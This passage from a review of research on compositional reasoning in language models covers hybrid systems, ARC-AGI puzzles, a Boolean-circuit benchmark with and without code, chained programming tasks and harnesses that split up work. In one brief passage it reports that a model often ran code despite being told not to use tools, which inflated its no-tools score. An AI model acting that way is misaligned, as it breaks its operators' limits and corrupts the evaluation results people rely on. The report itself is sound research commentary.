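Stein and colleagues respond that the gap shrinks as prompted models grow, and that part of the trained hybrids' lead is illusory. On the leaf task, human judges checked cases where only the trained hybrid named the species correctly, and found that it had the right intermediate symbols in 16% of them. On CLUTRR the figure was zero. The trained hybrid was also more fragile, losing 21 points when 3% noise was added to images of handwritten arithmetic, while the prompted one lost 6. Much stronger models have since replaced the prompted models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the remaining gaps are probably out of date.

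In both kinds of hybrid, people wrote the program. Stein and colleagues regard choosing the symbols and the program as the main unsolved problem, and ARC-AGI-2 tests this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

In *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid for these puzzles without training any network. They work for CoreThink AI, which developed the system, so they have an interest in its success. Ordinary code finds the objects in each grid, with help from a language model in ambiguous cases. Another language model looks for 22 possible patterns, such as filling an enclosed hole with a colour. The system keeps the patterns that recur across the examples and passes them as hints to Grok-4,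 which writes the answer.

Grok-4 solved 15.0% of the public puzzles with a single attempt at each answer grid, 17.5% with voting among several attempts, 20.5% with hints and 24.4% with both. Choosing between this system's answers and those of another solver raised the score to 30.8%. The gain from hints supports using prompted models as readers. But a language model, rather than a program, usually combines the patterns, and it sometimes failed to follow good hints. Failures were concentrated in puzzles that needed several stages of reasoning about relations, or groupings that the 22 patterns don't cover. Das and colleagues designed those patterns by hand from 100 training puzzles and needed a new set for a different visual test.

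Other systems have since done far better. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test. Language models have also advanced on ARC-AGI-3, a successor with interactive puzzles and no stated rules or goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with a standard set-up that lets it carry its own notes forward. The failures of Das and colleagues' hybrid on multi-stage puzzles are therefore better evidence of limits in its 22 patterns and its 2025 language models than of a lasting limit on depth.

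## Boolean circuits and chained programs, with and without code

People wrote the reasoning program in most of the hybrids for visual puzzles, but a language model with a code interpreter can write its own. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measures how much this helps as a problem grows. Its task has an exact solution that fits in a few lines of code and is designed to limit shortcuts.

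### Finding the next term of a circuit

The task is to work out a Boolean circuit, a formula over on/off switches, from examples of its output. The circuit is a list of terms, each equal to 1 if all its switches are on and 0 otherwise. The output is the exclusive-or of the terms, which is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1 and 0 otherwise. The model receives the first g terms and 32 rows, each showing the position of every switch and the resulting output, called the label. It must name the next term.

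Every term has its own control switch and three data switches from a shared set of 12. In each row, the next term's control switch is on and all later terms' control switches are off, so later terms can't affect the label. The prompt identifies the control switch, which leaves only the three data switches to find. There are 220 possible sets of three, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

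A smaller example has six data switches, A to F, and each term uses two of them. Term 1 uses A and B, term 2 uses B and D, and term 3 uses C and E. The model has to find term 4.

| Row | Control switches on | Data switches on | Known terms equal to 1 | Label | Value of term 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | A, B, D, F | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | A, C, D, E | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4 | B, C, D, E | 3 | 1 | 0 |

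In row 1, two known terms equal 1 and cancel each other out. The label is 1, so term 4 must equal 1, and its data switches must be among A, B, D and F. In row 2, one known term equals 1 but the label is 0, so term 4 must equal 1 again to cancel it, and its switches must be among A, C, D and E. Only A and D are on in both rows, so they are the answer. Row 3 is consistent with this, since A is off and term 4 equals 0.

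A program can solve the full-sized problem the same way, by cancelling the known terms in each row, trying all 220 sets of data switches and keeping the one that fits every row. In at least 99.6% of problems with these settings, only one set fits.

The known terms give no clue to the next one, because Koplow and colleagues draw each term at random. The rows alone are almost useless too, because the known terms scramble the labels. Suppose a term equals 1 with probability ρ when its control switch is on, and m of the known terms have their control switches on. To a solver that doesn't know those terms, the chance that the label matches the next term's value differs from one half by only

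½|1 − 2ρ|^m.

Ten of the 12 data switches are on in every row, which makes ρ about 0.545. The difference is then 0.4 percentage points when m is 2, and less than 0.00001 points when m is 7, a typical value with 15 known terms. Keeping ρ near one half also balances the labels, so a solver can't exploit an excess of 1s. A solver also can't safely ignore any of the known terms, because overlooking a single one makes it get the next term's value wrong in about 27% of rows.

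### Writing the program and running it

The benchmark tests the Diligent Learner, a method that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua published in 2025. They argue that a language model could solve very long problems by proposing one step at a time, with a checker that returns it to the last correct step after a mistake. If each proposal is right with probability at least γ, a solution of T steps needs at most roughly T log(T/δ)/γ proposals, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The search stays practical only if γ doesn't shrink towards zero as the solution grows. Koplow and colleagues therefore give the model a correct list of earlier terms and measure how often it finds the next one.

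Four small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, did badly without code. The weakest did no better than guessing even with one known term. The best was much more accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart on small circuits, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 15 known terms and was close to chance by 31.

Larger models solved larger problems before failing in much the same way. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten problems with 15 known terms, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six of the ten. With 127 known terms, each solved three out of 100, and with 255, both performed at about chance. With code execution, both were nearly perfect at every size.

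As with Tower of Hanoi, the program hardly changes as the problem grows, so the remaining work is mostly copying data. With 255 known terms, the circuit's 32 rows contain at least 8,500 switch positions. Koplow and colleagues see copying this data through the model's context as the approach's main weakness.

The Qwen3 models also improved with code, but one attempt at a program was often not enough on large circuits. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model did better the more often it could run its code and revise it based on the result. At 31 known terms, code raised average token use by at most about 35%, and the 30-billion-parameter models frequently used fewer tokens with code than without it.

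A control experiment tested whether having a program helps models that cannot run it. The models kept the record, including the program, of a previous step with 31 known terms, but they could not run any code to find the next term. They scored between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing. The program therefore did not help them unless an interpreter ran it.

Koplow and colleagues conclude that progress towards superintelligence depends less on longer searches than on building and using tools. Their task suits tools unusually well, since a short program solves it exactly. It also makes blind search look more effective than it usually is, because there are only 220 possible answers and a perfect checker. A model that guessed without repeating itself would find each term within 220 tries, so a low γ makes this search longer but not impossible.

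Models can also use tools when told not to. In an earlier round of tests with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, Opus often ran code anyway, which inflated its no-tools score. Nobody seems to have published results on this benchmark for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which was almost perfect on Mohsenvand's algorithm problems without tools, so the problem size at which models fail without code may have changed.

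### Is the number of terms a depth?

Koplow and colleagues call g the depth, but the known terms don't depend on one another. A solver can evaluate them all at once and then combine the results in pairs. Combining takes four rounds for 15 terms and eight for 255. Over 32 rows, the number of term evaluations grows 17-fold, from 480 to 8,160, while the longest chain of dependent operations only about doubles. In principle, a transformer can even compute an exclusive-or in a fixed number of layers.

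Reconstructing a whole circuit from scratch would require deep composition, because the model would have to work out each term before finding the next. If it is given the correct earlier terms, it does not have to work them out.

A constant error rate per evaluation explains Opus's results fairly well. If its 60% at 15 terms reflects small, independent mistakes, any of which makes the answer wrong, then it should score 0.6^(127/15), or 1.3%, at 127 terms, plus a few lucky guesses. It scored 3%. GPT-5.6's accuracy fell more steeply than a constant error rate predicts. Its 3% at 127 terms would imply 66% at 15, but it solved all ten problems at that size, which a model with 66% accuracy would do only about 2% of the time. It may have worked less carefully on the larger circuits or stopped before finishing them. Both comparisons are imprecise because there were only ten problems at 15 terms.

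To separate nesting from the amount of work, an experiment needs two tasks that are equally long but differ in how far a solver can work in parallel. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a pair. One task is to add a list of numbers from 0 to 59, starting again from 0 after 59, like minutes on a clock. The other is to combine a list of rotations from the group A₅, the 60 rotations that leave a regular dodecahedron looking the same. The lists are the same length, and both tasks have 60 possible answers. But the order of the numbers doesn't matter, and a fixed number of layers can add them however long the list is. For the rotations, the number of layers must grow with the list, under a standard but unproved assumption.

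Experimenters could give a model both tasks under arbitrary names, with the full table of combinations, and allow no written steps. The likely cause of failure would be the amount of work if accuracy fell at the same length on both tasks, and nesting if it fell earlier on the rotations. The test needs more than a task in which order matters. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) uses S₃, the six ways to rearrange three objects, as the smallest group of rearrangements in which order matters, but a fixed number of layers can still handle it.

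The comparison would have to exclude written steps because they let a model do either task one item at a time. He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 items. Models that wrote the running result after each item solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased those results. Models that answered immediately failed on lists that were too long for their number of layers, and adding layers increased the length at which they failed.

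The evidence is mixed. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) capped the output of models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters at as few as 32 tokens, then let them write out their steps. Writing out steps helped more on benchmarks whose problems require deeper circuits (rank correlation 0.66), and the benefit was not related to the length of the output. But those benchmarks also differ in many other ways. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), two models lost count of identical items at 89 and 115, yet could follow chains of links, each pointing to the next, well beyond those lengths. A long chain of dependent steps can therefore be easier for a model than a long count, even though counting can be done in parallel.

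GPT-5.6 and Opus could reason at length before answering the circuit problems, so they weren't limited by the number of layers in a single forward pass. The more plausible limit is how much work they could do without making a mistake.

### Programs that feed one another

Fang, He and colleagues (2026) built harder programming problems in *CODEWALK* by joining existing ones. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on four kinds of problem. The level N is the number of original problems that each new one combines.

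In three of the four kinds, the output of one function becomes the input of the next:

- In complexity analysis, the model judges how the running time of the whole chain grows with the size of the input.
- In clone equivalence, it compares two chains and decides whether they always give the same result.
- In proof completion, it adds the annotations that Verus, a program that checks proofs about code, needs to verify every function and the chain as a whole.

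In bug repair, the fourth kind, the model has to fix N bugs in the same project at once. These bugs share files but don't form a chain.

| Task | Model | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity analysis | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 65% | 58% | 35% |
| | Kimi K3 | 64% | 60% | 49% | 39% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 54% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Clone equivalence | GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% | 90% | 89% | 72% |
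| | Kimi K3 | 95% | 88% | 91% | 73% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 79% | 57% | 50% | 11% |
| Proof completion | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 69% | 35% | 0% |
| | Kimi K3 | 88% | 70% | 58% | 0% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bug repair | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 87% | 79% | – |
| | Kimi K3 | 82% | 62% | 44% | – |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 18% | 7% | – |

Complexity analysis requires real composition because each function's running time depends on the size of the previous function's output. A function that takes n log n steps on a list of n items takes about n² log n steps if the function before it turns n items into n². A mistake about the size of one output therefore carries through to the analysis of every later function. The performance of GPT-5.6 and Kimi declined gradually as functions were added, while Qwen's collapsed as soon as there were two.

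Qwen's sharp drop in accuracy is weak evidence that it can't combine two functions, because almost all of its failures were timeouts, in which it gave no answer within 4,096 tokens and 300 seconds. Its 11% score on ten-function clone problems also suggests missing answers, since guessing between two choices would average 50%.

The strong models' gradual decline on complexity analysis is also hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues discarded chains whose answer matched that of their slowest function, since a model could solve those without composing. This kept 83% of candidate chains with two functions but fewer than 4% of those with ten, so the long chains are an unusual selection. Models can also reach the right category by faulty reasoning. On Chapra and colleagues' three tasks, 14.5% of correct answers followed mistaken intermediate steps.

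In clone equivalence, the models remained good at noticing differences but increasingly reported ones that weren't there. When all ten pairs of functions were equivalent, GPT-5.6 was right 46% of the time and Kimi 51%. If a model has to judge every pair correctly, these figures correspond to about 93% reliability per pair. The same calculation gives 90% to 95% for two and three pairs, compared with 98% for a single pair. Per-pair reliability dropped when there was more than one pair to compare, but it didn't keep falling as the chain grew.

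GPT-5.6 completed 94% of proofs for single functions but only 35% for three chained functions, where a constant error rate per function would predict 83%. In a chain, each function's annotations must specify enough about its output to justify the next call, which isn't necessary for a function on its own. The model had ten rounds to repair each proof, and its failed proofs used all ten. At ten functions, GPT-5.6 wrote 19 proofs that Verus accepted, but each omitted required parts of the specification.

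The bug-repair results show that accuracy can fall even when the tasks don't form a chain. Fang and colleagues attribute all of GPT-5.6's failures to interference, which they define as failing to fix a set of bugs together when the model could fix each one separately. GPT-5.6 fixed every bug separately, so all its failures on sets of bugs had to count as interference. The model wasn't told how many bugs there were, and it had the same time and cost limits for three bugs as for one, so some of these failures may not have been caused by one repair disturbing another.

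Accuracy still fell in bug repair, where the models could run code, and in proof completion, where a proof checker tested their work. Running code removes the difficulty when a short program computes the answer, as in the circuit task, but it can't by itself find the cause of a bug or determine what a function should guarantee.

Fang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful solutions. Training only on single-bug problems raised its success on two-bug problems from 18% to 43%, roughly what its better performance on single bugs would predict. Adding two-bug and three-bug problems to the training raised two-bug success to 52%. Success on three-bug problems rose only from 7% to 13%, even though the training included them.

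### Unrelated tasks in one prompt

Combining problems also gives a model more to do in one response. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* by putting several unrelated questions in one prompt. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts when asked alone, and scored each answer separately. Because no answer depends on another, adding questions makes the prompt longer without increasing composition depth.

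Accuracy still fell in every model on most of the eight datasets. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points when it answered ten questions together. Li and colleagues measured accuracy per question, so the drop isn't due to one mistake making a longer answer wrong. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so lack of space doesn't explain the drop either.

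The models spent less reasoning on each question. If a model uses T(1) tokens on a question by itself and T(k) when the prompt contains k questions, then approximately

T(k)/T(1) = k^m,

with m at a median of −0.54 across open models and datasets. With ten questions, each gets 10^−0.54, or 29%, of its usual reasoning. The total still grows, but the model does less than three times as much reasoning for ten times as many questions. Nobody had told the models to economise, and Li and colleagues call this an implicit thinking budget.

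Models shortened their reasoning by a similar fraction on questions that normally needed a little reasoning and on those that needed a lot. Performance fell most on the questions that needed long reasoning, presumably because less of that reasoning was unnecessary. It did not fall on two datasets of easy questions, and most models improved on them. Each model tended to fail on the same questions regardless of group size, but those questions differed between models.

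Li and colleagues tested whether shorter reasoning could cause the errors by giving models one question at a time and cutting off their reasoning at the length they had used for that question when it was in a group. The models failed on the same kinds of question, and accuracy fell even further than it had in groups, perhaps because the models couldn't adapt their reasoning to the cutoff in advance. Shorter reasoning is therefore enough to produce losses of this kind, although cutting a model off abruptly isn't the same as the model producing shorter reasoning on its own.

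The size of the effect varies. Qwen3.8 27B, a newer model, had a median m of −0.15, so each question in a ten-question prompt gets 71% of its usual reasoning. Opus lost only 0.9 points with six questions per prompt on the full GPQA-Diamond set, which includes questions it didn't always answer correctly. The detailed measurements of reasoning length cover only open models, so the explanation is less certain for Opus.

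If a model's accuracy falls when ten steps form a chain, the cause may be the dependence between the steps, or the model may be giving each step less attention. Testing the same ten steps in one prompt, without links between them, is a useful control for claims about depth because it would show how much of the loss remains without the chain.

CodeWalk lacks this comparison. In clone equivalence, the drop from 98% to between 90% and 95% per pair is about the size of Opus's loss on unrelated questions, so sharing a prompt might account for it. The circuit benchmark also lacks the comparison, and a model that does less work on each term as the list grows would make more mistakes per term. Shojaee and colleagues saw reasoning models write less once puzzles passed a certain size, although the larger puzzles required more moves.

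### Programs that divide the work

A system can give each part of a problem enough attention by handling it in a separate call to the model. Meyerson and colleagues did this for Tower of Hanoi, but they decided themselves to divide the problem into single moves. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models to choose how to divide a problem.

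A harness is the program around a language model that decides what text goes into each call and what happens to the reply. In an ordinary agent harness, every call includes the history so far, which grows longer and less like the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues mainly used a Recursive Language Model (RLM), which keeps a long input outside the prompt. The main model writes code that examines parts of the input and calls further copies of a model on small pieces.

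Suppose the task is to count how many of several thousand questions ask about a place. The code can divide the list into short batches, have a copy of the model label each batch, and add up the results. A list eight times as long needs more batches, but no single model call gets harder. Zhang and colleagues describe these calls as locally in-distribution, meaning each is a familiar kind of problem even if the whole task is new.

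They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Inside the RLM, the model improved on the long versions as it improved on the short ones. Without a harness, the same model often learned the short versions faster but improved less on the long ones. A harness that could run code but not call further copies of the model did well on tasks that code alone could solve, such as following links in a graph, but worse on tasks that required judging many pieces of text.

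These long tasks mostly add material without requiring longer chains of dependent steps. The batches in the counting example don't depend on each other, so success at eight times the length isn't evidence of deeper composition.

The gains from training didn't always transfer to harder tasks. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 points on eight harder benchmarks without a harness and 46.1 inside the RLM. Reinforcement learning on the short tasks added only 2.4 points, and scores fell on three of the eight benchmarks.

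A more tailored method worked better. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark, propose a program that would solve them, and construct artificial tasks with the same solution. Training Qwen3.8-27B on solutions to these tasks raised its average to 58.5, with about half as many tokens. The gain is evidence that a model can learn how to divide a problem by training on unrelated content. But Opus had already chosen a suitable division for each benchmark, so the trained model didn't have to discover one.

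Zhang and colleagues also arranged tasks in chains of four, where the model had to solve each task to unlock the next. They chose tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time when given separately. At that rate it should complete about 90% of the chains, but it completed 55.2%, usually working through all four tasks in one growing history. Suggesting in the prompt that the model hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered the completion rate to 47.2%, while training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5%.

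The same extra training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B from 19.3% to 9.9%, so delegation helped only a model that could already solve the individual tasks. Solving one task in a chain gave access to the next but no information needed to answer it. The improvement therefore came from keeping each task's text separate, much as smaller groups of questions protected accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiments.
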